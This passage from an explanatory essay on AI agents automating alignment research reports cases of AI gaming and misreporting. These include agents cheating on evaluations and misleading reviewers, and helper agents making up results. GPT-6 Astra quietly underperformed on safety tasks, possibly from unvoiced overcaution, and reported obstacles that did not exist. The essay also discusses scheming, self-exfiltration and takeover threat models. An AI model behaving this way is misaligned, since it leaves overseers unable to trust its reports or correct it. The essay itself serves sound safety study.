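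#### Cheating and the change of title

An AI monitor checked the records of all 1,601 attempts for signs of cheating, and Opus 4.8 then reviewed the suspicious ones. It confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, it used training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some attempts fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for its failure.

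The true rate may be higher because the figure includes only what the monitors caught, and the final reviewer was the same model as the agents. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that an agent more intent on a high score could manipulate the evaluation itself.

A later version of the paper dropped "reliably" from the title and added "well-characterized" before "alignment failures". The text also became more cautious. The earlier version said that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decided whether a fix worked, while the later one refers to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations". The new title is more accurate, because the agents made progress on failures that people had already identified, defined and learned to measure. Chen and colleagues say that if a failure is new or too rare to have a benchmark, agents would have nothing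 to optimise. They did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

### A weaker model improving a stronger one

In most of the August study, a powerful model worked on much weaker ones. Leike's plan requires weaker models to align stronger ones, so Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 try to fix all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, and Opus 4.8 scores 158. The early version had received some training with alignment-relevant data, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

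Sonnet 5 could create training data but not invent new training methods. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. Chen and colleagues rejected any that made one of the ten failures significantly worse, led the model to refuse more harmless requests, or made it more aware that it was taking a test. The best solution used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% for alignment in the Petri tests. The released version of Opus 4.8, after its full alignment training, scored 72%.

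The result shows that a model can help align a somewhat stronger one when people supply a good measure of success. But two points on the index is a small difference, and Sonnet 5 is far more capable than GPT-4 was. It is an open question whether a much weaker model could do the same.

The two alignment scores are also less comparable than they look, because Petri was an independent check in the earlier experiments, while here Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score itself. Chen and colleagues caution that the result covers only the ten failures and does not apply directly to overall alignment. A production model also has to behave well in situations that none of these tests include.

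### Open-ended research questions

Both Anthropic experiments gave agents a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents the central question of a research paper that its authors had not yet published, with no score to improve. They then asked those authors to review the agents' answer as they would a conference submission. The agents could not look up the findings, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

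They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One, by a group that included researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, a topic close to alignment. The other was about detecting when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8, the model that had done so well in the August study. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate allowance for experiments.

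The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. They did better than the research team's collaborators had expected. Before the results were in, nine of the eleven who answered the question predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

The reviewers nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were sensible and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents abandoned those ideas after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. On the personas question, the agent had planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours, but settled on one after five hours. On the other question, the agent argued from a few failed attempts that no detector of the desired kind could exist, which the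 reviewer called "a huge leap".

The agents' handling of criticism is especially relevant to automated alignment. Each could send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. That reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same problems that human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning their studies. They also gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewing tool that was more lenient than the rest. Kirgis and colleagues cannot tell how good the AI reviews were, because the test included no good paper for the reviewers to accept.

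Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped their more marketable claims and reported negative results. Helper agents made up or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent caught this each time. Training a model on harmful answers to a narrow set of questions can make it misbehave much more widely. In the work on personas, the agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect, a result that interested the original authors.

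Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which could have influenced the study's design or interpretation. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing worth publishing. They also had far less time than the original authors, although lack of resources does not seem to have been the main obstacle, since both agents left more than half of their model-use budget unspent.

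A poor set-up could also have held the agents back, so the team repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using OpenAI's own agent software. The model found a real dataset, which was an improvement, but it used its whole budget in just over two days and produced no original contribution. The failure was therefore not limited to one model or one set of tools.

Together with the August study, these results suggest that the agents' success depended heavily on the scoring system. An agent with a leaderboard can try a poor idea, see its score and move on, so it does not need to judge in advance which ideas are good. On an open-ended question, it has to decide for itself whether a failed experiment was too weak a test or the idea was wrong.

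### Choosing what to research

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this kind of judgement directly with *TASTE*, a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal that experienced safety researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed close to chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agents.

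With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the ranking of the models means little. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals addressed the same question, models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered it. The researchers think future models could do as well as people.

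The researchers' estimated agreement was only 53% before they discussed the proposals. It rose to 68% after Baig and colleagues had them talk through their disagreements in pairs and kept only the judgements in which the researchers were strongly confident. It reached 77% when the comparisons were limited to proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. TASTE therefore covers choices on which people largely agree, and these were still hard for most models. On closer choices, there may be no reliable human answer to train a model on. Agreement among researchers also doesn't prove that the preferred project would have turned out better.

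No large benchmark yet covers the full range of alignment research. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, November 2026) proposed one. AISafetyResearchBench would collect tasks with easily verified numerical results, such as finding a hidden flaw in a model, making a model resist jailbreaks, or improving a small model through further training. It could show researchers which tasks they can delegate to which models, and it would give AI companies a public ranking to compete on. Smaller benchmarks already cover particular skills, and companies measure other skills internally.

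Such a benchmark would deliberately leave out the decision about which numbers are worth improving and why. frmsaul also thinks some problems would be hard to turn into scored tasks, including whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. That is the central question for anyone who hopes to align superintelligence. The proposal assumes people would keep doing this work, and have more time for it, once models took over the measurable tasks.

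### A capable model that did less on safety tasks

A model can also fail to do useful work that it is capable of. In August 2026, OpenAI researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, was adding unnecessary steps to alignment tasks, dropping solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a news report on OpenAI's findings, describes a researcher whose project on model sabotage made no progress for days until they switched to a different model.

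OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks that differed only in names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on AI capabilities. According to the results thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no difference between the two versions.

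Some commentators, including frmsaul, have called this sandbagging, meaning deliberately performing below one's ability. OpenAI favours a simpler explanation. Safety research often involves tasks that look harmful out of context, such as training a model to evade a monitor, and Astra may have become too cautious about them without openly refusing. The gap shrank to less than one percentage point when OpenAI excluded every case where the model's written reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. IT之家 reports that OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to hide abilities or obstruct safety research, but could not rule out motives that never appeared in the written reasoning.

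Whatever the cause, quiet underperformance is a serious problem for research because it can lead a team to conclude that a promising technique does not work. An open refusal would only delay a researcher by a few minutes. OpenAI's monitors missed the behaviour in most of the sessions where its researchers first noticed it. The gap also grew from almost nothing to six points during Astra's reinforcement learning, so training meant to improve the model made it relatively less useful for safety work.

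None of these studies covers the newer models now available. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's assessment that these two models behave much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but are more likely to leave out known obstacles when they report on their work.

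## Whether a model too weak to help is also too weak to be dangerous

Leike said that if no model was good enough to help with alignment, the problem would be less urgent and there would be more time to solve it. He did not spell out his reasoning, but it seems to rest on three premises:

1. If AI progress slows enough, no model will be useful for alignment research.
2. A model that cannot help with alignment is neither superintelligent nor able to build superintelligence.
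3. The urgency of alignment work depends on how much time remains before superintelligence.

If all three premises are true, a team that has no useful model because progress has slowed also has more time than it expected. Premise 1 is nearly true by definition, since it only requires a large enough slowdown. Premise 3 leaves out other reasons for doing the work early. Premise 2 is a claim about the order in which AI systems acquire abilities, and it could be false.

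### What the argument needs to be true

A model has reached the danger threshold when it could disempower humanity despite the safeguards in place. This is a much higher bar than being able to do harm. A model might help a criminal or damage a company's systems without being able to take control away from people in general. Usefulness and danger can combine in four ways:

| | Could not disempower humanity | Could disempower humanity |
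|---|---|---|
| **Useful for alignment research** | People get help at limited risk | People get help but depend on the AI not to turn on them |
| **Not useful for alignment research** | People get no help but have more time | People get no help and have no extra time |

Leike's conclusion holds only if the bottom-right cell is empty. If a model could be dangerous without being useful, researchers could not assume they had time to spare just because models were not yet helping them.

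Suppose capability is a single quantity, and models become useful at level *U* and dangerous at level *D*. A model too weak to be useful is certain to be too weak to be dangerous only if *U* ≤ *D*. If models became useful at 60 and dangerous at 50, a model at 55 would be dangerous but not useful.

Models become useful for different kinds of alignment research at different levels of capability, so the premise is easier to defend for some kinds than for others. Leike was imagining a model that was not good at "any of the really useful alignment research tasks", so his argument only requires that models become good at one of these tasks before they become dangerous. This seems to have happened, since by 2026 models could improve training methods when they had a benchmark to aim at, and people were still in control.

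The premise that a model too weak to help is also too weak to be dangerous is more doubtful for conceptual research. If models could run experiments but not do conceptual research, people would lack the help they most need and could not assume the models were harmless.

The reason a model is unhelpful also matters. Leike said GPT-4 failed because it was not smart enough, and a model with that limitation is probably less dangerous too. But a capable model may be unhelpful because its developers have not trained it for the work, or because it is too cautious, as GPT-6 Astra seems to have been on safety tasks. In those cases, the model's unhelpfulness is no reason for a team to think it has more time.

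Finally, the premise has to hold for every developer. One team might have no useful model while a competitor has a model that is both useful and dangerous. A reader made a similar point in a comment on Carlsmith's essay about using AI labour to make AI safer. The essay treats capability as a single line with a safe range, and the reader objected that each developer has its own line and that humanity's survival depends on all of them.

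### Why a dangerous AI could probably do alignment research

Carlsmith expects that any AI able to cause a loss of control could also do alignment research as well as top human experts. He gives little argument for this, but the view is understandable. To take control from people who were resisting, an AI would probably need to plan over long periods, solve unfamiliar technical problems and predict how people would respond. An AI with these skills would probably make a good researcher.

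Carlsmith adds that AIs that had escaped human control would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for themselves. An AI building a more capable successor would need to make sure the successor shared its aims, which is much the same problem people face now. He concludes that somebody would probably have had an AI capable of serving as an alignment MVP for at least some time before any loss of control.

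The argument about successors is the weaker of the two, because an AI could take over first and face the problem later. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a post by Greenblatt and Stastny on when people should let AI systems take over managing AI risk. They think it unlikely, but possible, that an AI could take over before AI could automate all safety work. Such an AI might then find that it could not align a successor. It could stop building more capable systems and make people work on the problem, or it could keep improving AI until some system could solve it, and risk that system turning against it. A cautious AI might prefer to wait until it could align its successors, but a reckless one might not. As Carlsmith notes, people would be no better off if the AI that displaced them then failed to solve its own alignment problem.

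Another reason to expect usefulness to come first is that the same weaknesses hold back both alignment research and capability research. Carlsmith points out that models already cheat on the kinds of coding task that capability research involves, and that a flattering model could endorse a developer's bad plan for building more powerful AI. Developers therefore have a strong commercial reason to fix these problems, and until they do, the problems will also slow the arrival of more dangerous systems. The study by Kirgis and colleagues provides some evidence that the weaknesses are shared, since their agents failed in much the same way on an ordinary machine learning question as on one close to alignment.

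However, such weaknesses hinder alignment research more than capability research. If a model's mistake ruins a training run, the developer loses money and tries again. A similar mistake in the evidence that a system is safe might go unnoticed until the system causes a catastrophe. Capability researchers can therefore make good use of models that are still too unreliable for the most important alignment work.

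Carlsmith's argument is also only about what a dangerous AI *could* do. An AI that was scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursued aims its developers did not intend, might be capable of excellent alignment research but hold back its best work or sabotage what it produced. For the people relying on it, this AI would be in the bottom-right cell, because it would be dangerous and give them no useful research. They might also mistake its poor work for a lack of ability and conclude that they had more time. Carlsmith thinks it very unlikely that the models of 2025 were scheming. Still, before drawing Leike's conclusion about a future model, developers would have to rule out that it was underperforming on purpose.

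### How AI could become dangerous first

Models might automate capability research before they are good at conceptual alignment research. Leike considered a similar possibility in his 2022 post on the alignment MVP. He wrote that machine learning research might already be getting automated by the time an AI system contributed significantly to alignment research. He thought this automation would probably happen whether or not anyone built an alignment MVP.

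Carlsmith calls it "uneven capability arrival" when the skills needed to make AI safer arrive much later than the skills needed to automate AI research and development. Conceptual research offers no precise score to train on, so he suggests that developers might get good conceptual work from AI only by training it on measurable tasks until its general abilities carried over to everything else. This could require a much more powerful system, with a greater risk of scheming, than training it directly for conceptual work would.

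This possibility directly threatens premise 2, which says that a model that cannot help with alignment also cannot build superintelligence. A model could be poor at deciding what an alignment test should measure and still be very good at finding more efficient ways to train AI. But it could probably help with alignment by running experiments, since, as Cotton-Barratt argues, empirical alignment research needs nearly the same abilities as capability research. People would then have plenty of help running experiments but too little help deciding which questions the experiments should answer. Whether people could make up for the shortfall would depend on how quickly the same model produced a more capable successor.

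People might also build superintelligence with little help from AI. Carlsmith notes that humans could do most of the work of creating AI systems that disempower humanity. In that case, current models being weak researchers would not limit how fast AI progressed. Leike avoids this objection only by assuming that progress has slowed.

Redwood Research describes another way an AI could become dangerous before it can help. Many questions in alignment have little data, so an AI might have to learn from a few examples as efficiently as a top human expert does. An AI that could learn this efficiently could also train on far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime, and it might then quickly become superhuman at almost everything. If conceptual research needs this ability, AI will be extremely powerful by the time it can do the research, or soon afterwards.

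Greenblatt and Stastny's best guess is that AI does not need to learn this efficiently, since it could make up for slower learning with more data and its other advantages. They are not confident about this. Even if they are wrong, learning on this scale might take so much computing power that an AI could learn this way for only a few tasks. It could then do the research without becoming superhuman at everything else.

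AI also has advantages that could make it powerful without improving its judgment. Developers can run a very large number of copies of one model, each working much faster than a person. If well coordinated, these copies could write software or look for security flaws on an enormous scale, but they would not necessarily be any better at answering a question that none of them understood. Greenblatt and Stastny worry that such advantages could give AI superhuman influence while it was still well below the level needed to take over safety work.

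### Measuring which comes first

Leike told Filan that developers could measure dangerous and useful abilities separately and compare them. The dangerous abilities that most concerned him were telling consistent lies and "self-exfiltration", in which a model breaks through its developer's security and copies itself to computers elsewhere. It might also escape by persuading an engineer with access to do the copying. None of these requires much skill at alignment research.

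Leike thought that consistent lying was harder than it sounds. A model that lies only some of the time, or admits to lying when someone asks, would not deceive its developers for long. To find out how close models were to lying well, he proposed training one to deceive people for a harmless purpose, such as getting someone to say a catchphrase. The researchers would record how much help the model needed before it succeeded. He would not train a model to copy itself out of the company, because it might become good at doing so.

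Any comparison of a model's usefulness with its danger can only be rough. Researchers can measure how well a model hides a lie or breaks into a test system, but no safe test can show whether it could disempower humanity. There is also no good measure of how useful a model is for conceptual research. The closest is TASTE, which covers only fairly clear choices between research proposals.

Measurable abilities seem to be developing unevenly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the top level in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored close to chance on TASTE. These results come from different models and different kinds of evidence, but they fit the worry that skill at cyber attacks can develop faster than research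 judgement.

Models have also attacked real targets. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems while being tested on hacking.

Neither the Critical designation nor these break-ins amount to loss of control. Breaking into a computer system is one step towards disempowering humanity. An AI would still have to keep running after people noticed it, keep its money and computing power, and withstand efforts by companies and governments to stop it. After the break-ins, people could still shut the agents down, and both companies were able to pause some of their training or testing. OpenAI also kept Astra's full cyber abilities from the public.

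The break-ins are more relevant to the safeguards. The danger threshold depends on how good those safeguards are, so each failure is a reason to think the threshold is lower than developers had assumed.

### The sweet spot

People who plan to automate alignment research hope to use AI in the top-left cell of the table, where it is useful but not yet dangerous. Carlsmith calls this range of capability the "AI for AI safety sweet spot". He defines it by two conditions: AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically if people can get them to do the work, and disempowering humanity is not an option for them, given the measures people have taken to prevent it. A system with even a small but real chance of succeeding at this if it tried would fail the second condition.

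The sweet spot covers more than alignment research. Carlsmith also wants AI to help people assess risks and hold back dangerous development, for example by forecasting the effects of a new system or finding agreements that rival developers could verify. Each use may have its own sweet spot, since AI might, for instance, help with negotiations well before it could do expert alignment research.

Leike's argument about slow progress only requires AI to become useful no later than it becomes dangerous, so it does not need a sweet spot where AI is useful but not yet dangerous. If AI became both at the same level of capability, no model would be dangerous but useless, and premise 2 would be true. But people could not use AI for alignment research at any level without having to trust it. To automate alignment research safely without that trust, they need AI to become useful well before it becomes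 dangerous.

Carlsmith thinks it is unclear whether people will benefit from a sweet spot. There might not be one, and he accepts that AI could become dangerous before it becomes useful. AI could also improve too quickly for anyone to use the sweet spot, or people might fail to get good work from systems capable of it. They might not know when AI had reached the sweet spot.

Carlsmith calls the range above the danger threshold the "spicy zone", where AI could disempower humanity and people rely on it to choose not to. He thinks AI can still help with safety there, but only if researchers have already made enough progress in shaping what it wants. He also treats the danger as a matter of degree. It is greater if a few AI systems could take control easily and in many different ways than if a great many would have to cooperate on a difficult plan.

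Researchers can reduce their dependence on trust by starting with the work they can check best. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which developers first build agents that can do empirical alignment work and confirm that these agents are not scheming. The agents then help build the safety case, the structured evidence of safety, for the next generation, and so gradually take over more of the research. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that people could judge all of this evidence reliably, but the plan does not need AI to be good at conceptual research from the start. The first agents could be much weaker than an alignment MVP, and so are more likely to be below the danger threshold.

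### The view that AI able to solve alignment is already too dangerous

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, thinks no AI would be both capable enough to solve alignment and too weak to be dangerous. Carlsmith quotes him as saying that an AI working on the problem would have to understand AI design, human psychology, game theory and computer security. It would also have to think in detail about how AI systems fail, to prevent those failures. All this knowledge would also be useful to an AI trying to deceive people or escape from them.

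Yudkowsky also doubts that anyone could train an AI to imitate him successfully without it becoming dangerous, because he thinks a mind capable of that would start to reflect on itself. Nate Soares, who led MIRI with him, has endorsed a similar argument that good researchers keep asking what they are really trying to achieve, and that an AI that did the same might decide it wanted something other than what its developers intended.

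Yudkowsky would prefer to use AI for a narrower purpose, such as finding proteins that could make adults more intelligent. The AI would then need to understand biology but not human psychology or computer security, and the people it had helped could work on alignment. He thinks even this would probably kill everyone. According to a statement that Carlsmith quotes, both Yudkowsky and Soares believed in early 2024 that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence, and that people should first enhance themselves, for example by "uploading" (simulating a human brain on a computer).

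Carlsmith agrees that alignment research involves more dangerous subjects than most narrow research, and that this is a reason to use AI for the narrow kind. But developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text, so the models already know a good deal about psychology, hacking and alignment. Developers would have to change their training methods substantially to keep an AI ignorant of these subjects. He accepts that alignment research would make a model engage with them more, but thinks the extra risk is worth taking.

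He also thinks the alternatives have serious drawbacks. Most ways of making people more intelligent would take a long time, so governments and companies would have to hold back AI development. Even enhanced people would work slowly compared with AI, and nobody could copy them. Brain simulations would avoid those last two problems, but developing them would probably still require a significant slowdown.

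Carlsmith replies to the worry about reflection that individual AI systems may not need long-term goals to do research. The field of alignment has a long-term aim, but a system that analyses one experiment does not have to share it, and may not need to know much about its own situation. This is close to Leike's idea of dividing research into small, self-contained jobs. Carlsmith also points out that, if the argument is right, AI systems will be unable to do serious science at the level of top humans unless they are schemers, which is a strong prediction.

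The experiments of 2026 do little to settle the disagreement. They show that models can improve alignment training methods without becoming uncontrollable, so a model too weak to be dangerous can still do some useful work. But Yudkowsky's argument is about an AI that could solve the whole alignment problem, and no existing model comes close to that. His argument is less convincing if people can solve alignment by combining many limited pieces of work, without anyone having to understand the problem as a whole.

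Yudkowsky holds that any AI able to solve alignment would be dangerous, whereas premise 2 implies that any dangerous AI would be able to help with alignment. Both are true if a single ability makes AI useful and dangerous at once. But if AI becomes dangerous even slightly before it becomes useful, some systems will be dangerous without being able to solve the problem. OpenAI itself raised this possibility in its 2022 alignment plan, writing that the least capable models able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned.

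### Whether people can change the order

Models could become helpful before or after they become dangerous, because the level of capability at which they become dangerous depends partly on safeguards. People can raise that level without changing the models. Carlsmith suggests that AI could help by finding security flaws and proving that important software is free of them, which would leave an escaped model with fewer systems to break into. AI could also watch for escaped systems, detect attempts to manipulate people, and speed up the development of tests and vaccines for biological attacks. Carlsmith expects that these measures won't be enough for superintelligent systems, and that people will at some point have to rely partly on the AI's motivations.

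The other approach is to lower the usefulness threshold. Redwood Research proposes bringing forward the skills that safety research needs, so that AI can fully automate this work before it reaches the more dangerous levels of capability. Greenblatt and Stastny give three reasons:

- It would reduce the chance of an AI takeover before AI could do the safety work.
- People could hand the work to weaker systems, which are less likely to be schemers and easier to control if they are.
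- Those systems would have more time to work before other dangers arose.

The skills they have in mind are ones that companies might otherwise neglect, such as philosophical reasoning, anticipating safety problems, and making good decisions when feedback is poor or absent. Developers might train a model to make well-calibrated forecasts, or give it practice in safety research. They could also make it exceptionally good at one narrow skill, such as proving theorems, if a safety project needed that skill.

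In most circumstances, Greenblatt and Stastny would avoid making models more useful in general, because this would clearly speed up AI progress. They are also wary of improving models' ability to coordinate very large projects over long periods. AI would eventually need this skill to run safety work by itself, but the skill would also make a takeover easier, and early work on it would speed up capability research.

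The main risk of this approach is that the same skills would speed up capability research anyway. Models are bad at alignment research partly because they reason poorly about messy problems and become unreliable when nobody can check the answer, and these weaknesses also limit them in capability research. Training for one narrow skill can improve others, and there is some evidence that models trained on logic puzzles get better at unrelated mathematics. Asking a model to "think step by step" began as a simple way to get better answers and later helped inspire the training methods behind today's reasoning models. A technique that made models better at philosophy might also make them better at planning AI experiments.

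Faster progress would harm any safety effort that mainly needs time. Campaigners need time to win support for a slowdown, and engineers need it to develop ways to verify how companies use their computing power. Better AI might not help these efforts enough to make up for the lost time. If models became good at political persuasion, for example, the companies with the most computing power could use them to argue against restrictions.

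Supporters might reply that companies already spend so much on capability research that a small safety project would barely speed it up, and Carlsmith makes a similar point about safety work in general. This reply is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies are neglecting these skills and could improve them quickly. If that claim is true and the skills also help with capability research, even a small project could speed up that research a lot. The proposal is strongest for skills that help alignment much more than capability research, but nobody has yet shown that developers can improve such a skill without also improving the others.

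A different objection is that a lack of trust will limit the use of models in alignment research more than a lack of skill. People could not safely hand important alignment research to a very capable model if they suspected it of flattering them or hiding problems. Companies will probably improve models' reasoning anyway, because customers will pay for it, but they may not make models trustworthy enough for alignment research. If so, safety researchers would do better to work on making models honest, or on stopping them from behaving differently when they recognise a test. This work could also lower the usefulness threshold, because people could use more of what a model can already do. Most of this work would probably speed up AI progress less than work on reasoning would.

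Greenblatt and Stastny can fairly answer that skill and trust are connected. A model that has the skills for conceptual research at a lower level of general intelligence is less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. That advantage disappears if training the model in those skills also makes it more generally intelligent. Both sides therefore need to know how narrowly developers can improve a model's conceptual reasoning. Experiments could test this on models well below the danger threshold.

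Carlsmith describes a less demanding option, which is to prepare to use AI labour as soon as it becomes available, without trying to speed its arrival. Besides preparing training data and software, as Cotton-Barratt also recommends, developers can set aside computing power. People could then start using a model capable of the work as soon as it arrived, and so get more done before a dangerous one followed, though the extra computing power would not make the model any more intelligent.

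## What happens to alignment research if AI progress stalls

If AI progress slows down, the effect on alignment research depends on how capable models are at that point. Leike considered the case where models stay too weak for any of the really useful tasks. Models could also stop improving once they are useful but not yet dangerous, or keep improving at a slower pace.

### Three kinds of slowdown

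If models stall below the usefulness threshold, the plan to automate alignment research cannot start. People have to do the research themselves, and extra computing power does little to replace them. Leike thought this case tolerable.

A stall inside the sweet spot would be much better for the plan. Developers would have models that could help, and more dangerous ones would not soon follow. They could spend years getting better work out of the same models and finding faster ways to check it, since the time spent checking would still limit the pace of the research.

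If progress slows without stalling, models still become useful and then dangerous, but later. If it slows evenly, the time between the two also gets longer. If it slows only before models become useful, people get more time for their own research but no extra time to work with capable AI.

A stall in late 2026 would be a mixture of these cases. Models could keep improving training methods on a large scale, but they could not help much with conceptual research.

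### What people can do without capable AI

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, supports using AI to do alignment research but thinks people should also work on the hardest problems themselves. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) gives several reasons. Automation will probably arrive gradually, so people will still be doing much of the research when the hard problems appear. Developers may have to solve some of those problems just to align the automated researcher. People who have never worked on a problem will also find it difficult to tell an AI what to do about it, or to judge its work. If companies are racing each other, the automated researcher may not have enough time to finish.

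People can do much of the work he recommends without a very capable AI assistant. They can use interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to look for misalignment that does not show in its behaviour. They can build "model organisms", models deliberately trained to have a particular flaw, to test ways of detecting or removing it. They can study how training on one kind of example affects a model's behaviour elsewhere, so that they can predict the result of a training run. They can develop control methods, which make it hard for a misaligned model to sabotage the research it is doing.

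Few people are available to do all this, though estimates vary with what they include. An older forum post, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, put the number of alignment researchers worldwide at 300, with about seven on OpenAI's scalable alignment team. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* uses a wider definition and counts about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 do technical research and 500 work on policy, governance and advocacy. This total covers only organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety, so it leaves out many academics and company researchers who study the same problems. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimates that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks, including those at universities and the major AI companies.

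Money alone would not expand the field quickly, because experienced researchers can supervise only a few newcomers at a time. A long stall would ease this limit, since people who joined at the start could be supervising others a few years later. Even without growth, 600 technical researchers would do 3,000 person-years of work in a five-year stall. How much they achieved would depend on whether they could divide the work.

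### Serial and parallel research

In *A note about differential technological development*, Soares distinguishes parallel research, which many people can do at the same time, from serial research, in which each step depends on the one before. His example is an alignment project that takes 1,000 person-years. Of those, 900 divide into five-year pieces, so 180 people would finish them in five years. The other 100 are four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people work on them.

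Suppose superintelligence is 26 years away. Research that brings it forward by two years would leave too little time for the serial work, so the project would fail even if that research completed all 900 years of parallel work. A stall has the opposite effect. If superintelligence were 24 years away, a two-year delay would leave just enough time for the serial work. Soares chose the numbers for illustration and says his real view is more complicated, but he does think alignment lacks time for serial work more than anything else.

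He thinks observing how models behave is mostly parallel work, because many people can study many models at once, while finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals is mostly serial. In mathematics and physics, he argues, researchers have often built on slightly wrong ideas until a younger generation learned those ideas well enough to replace them. If alignment needs several rounds of this, five years will not be enough, however large the field is. A hundred new theorists might start a hundred lines of research, which would make it more likely that one succeeds, but each line would still take just as long.

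A stall below the usefulness threshold suits serial work because it gives researchers more years but no additional workers. Parallel work can more easily wait for better AI, since developers could then run many copies of a model at once. Ramez Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that adding agents speeds up work on many problems but brings quickly diminishing gains on harder ones, though he says there is less experimental data on this than he would like.

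AI could also shorten serial work by thinking faster than people. A system ten times as fast as a person could do 25 years of serial research in two and a half years if it could do every step and did not have to wait for experiments. Existing models are not good enough at conceptual research to do this. If they stopped improving, people would have more time for serial work but would have to do it at human speed.

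One reader of Soares's post objected that his examples came from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, whereas engineers can divide up much of their work, as they have done in wartime. Another replied that nobody yet knew how to align an AI even in principle, and that many engineers could help once somebody did. A further objection was that people may need the results of parallel research to find out which serial research matters. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a stall to work on theory, because a team could spend all the extra years on the wrong question.

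Better tools can also turn serial work into parallel work. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of engineers improving a robot factory. They have to try one round of changes after another, unless they have a simulator accurate enough to test many changes at once. Model organisms could similarly let alignment researchers test many methods at once on flaws they had created themselves, instead of waiting for new flaws to appear in each generation of models.

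### What researchers cannot learn from weaker models

Some alignment problems may appear only in more capable models. Interpretability research provides a mild example of why capability matters. One of Soares's readers noted that people cannot make sense of what very small image-recognition networks learn to detect, but can understand most of what larger ones detect. If progress had stopped at the small networks, researchers might have concluded that interpretability was hopeless.

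Hubinger thought most large language models of late 2025 were "pretty well aligned", but he did not find this very reassuring because people could still read a record of what a model had done and judge whether it was acceptable. They will not be able to do this reliably once a model's work is too complex for them to follow, and he thought no model had yet reached that point.

The misalignment researchers had found was also easy to recognise, because bad intentions showed up in the models' written reasoning or in made-up scenarios. Hubinger expects stronger models to hide such intentions better, partly because of how training selects among the characters a model can play. Training discourages a weak model from acting as it thinks a superintelligence would, because it does so badly. A stronger model does this better, so training may reinforce the character it plays, which could be a superintelligence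 that conceals bad aims.

Hubinger worries most about training AI on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. A system does better at these tasks if it gains money and influence and avoids being shut down. With enough of this training, it might come to pursue long-term goals of its own. It would then have a reason to behave well during training so that developers did not change those goals, and its good behavior would leave further training nothing to correct. In early 2024 Hubinger put the chance that this would be a catastrophic problem at 20% to 25%. In November 2025 he thought developers had done too little training on such tasks to have encountered the problem.

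Researchers may be able to study this problem before it arises naturally. Hubinger thought the models of late 2025 were just capable enough for people to build model organisms of it. A stall at that level would give researchers more time for this work, but they could not be sure that the artificial version behaved like the real one, because a flaw planted on purpose may be easier to detect than one that develops by itself. Greenblatt warns in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability.

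Greenblatt (2025), in *AIs at the current capability level may be important*, mostly agrees that safety research is less valuable now than it will be when the models people study are closer to the dangerous ones. But he expects some work on present models to remain useful, because developers may be unable to build much stronger models and still be confident that those models are not scheming. They would then have to rely on models of about the present level to monitor stronger ones.

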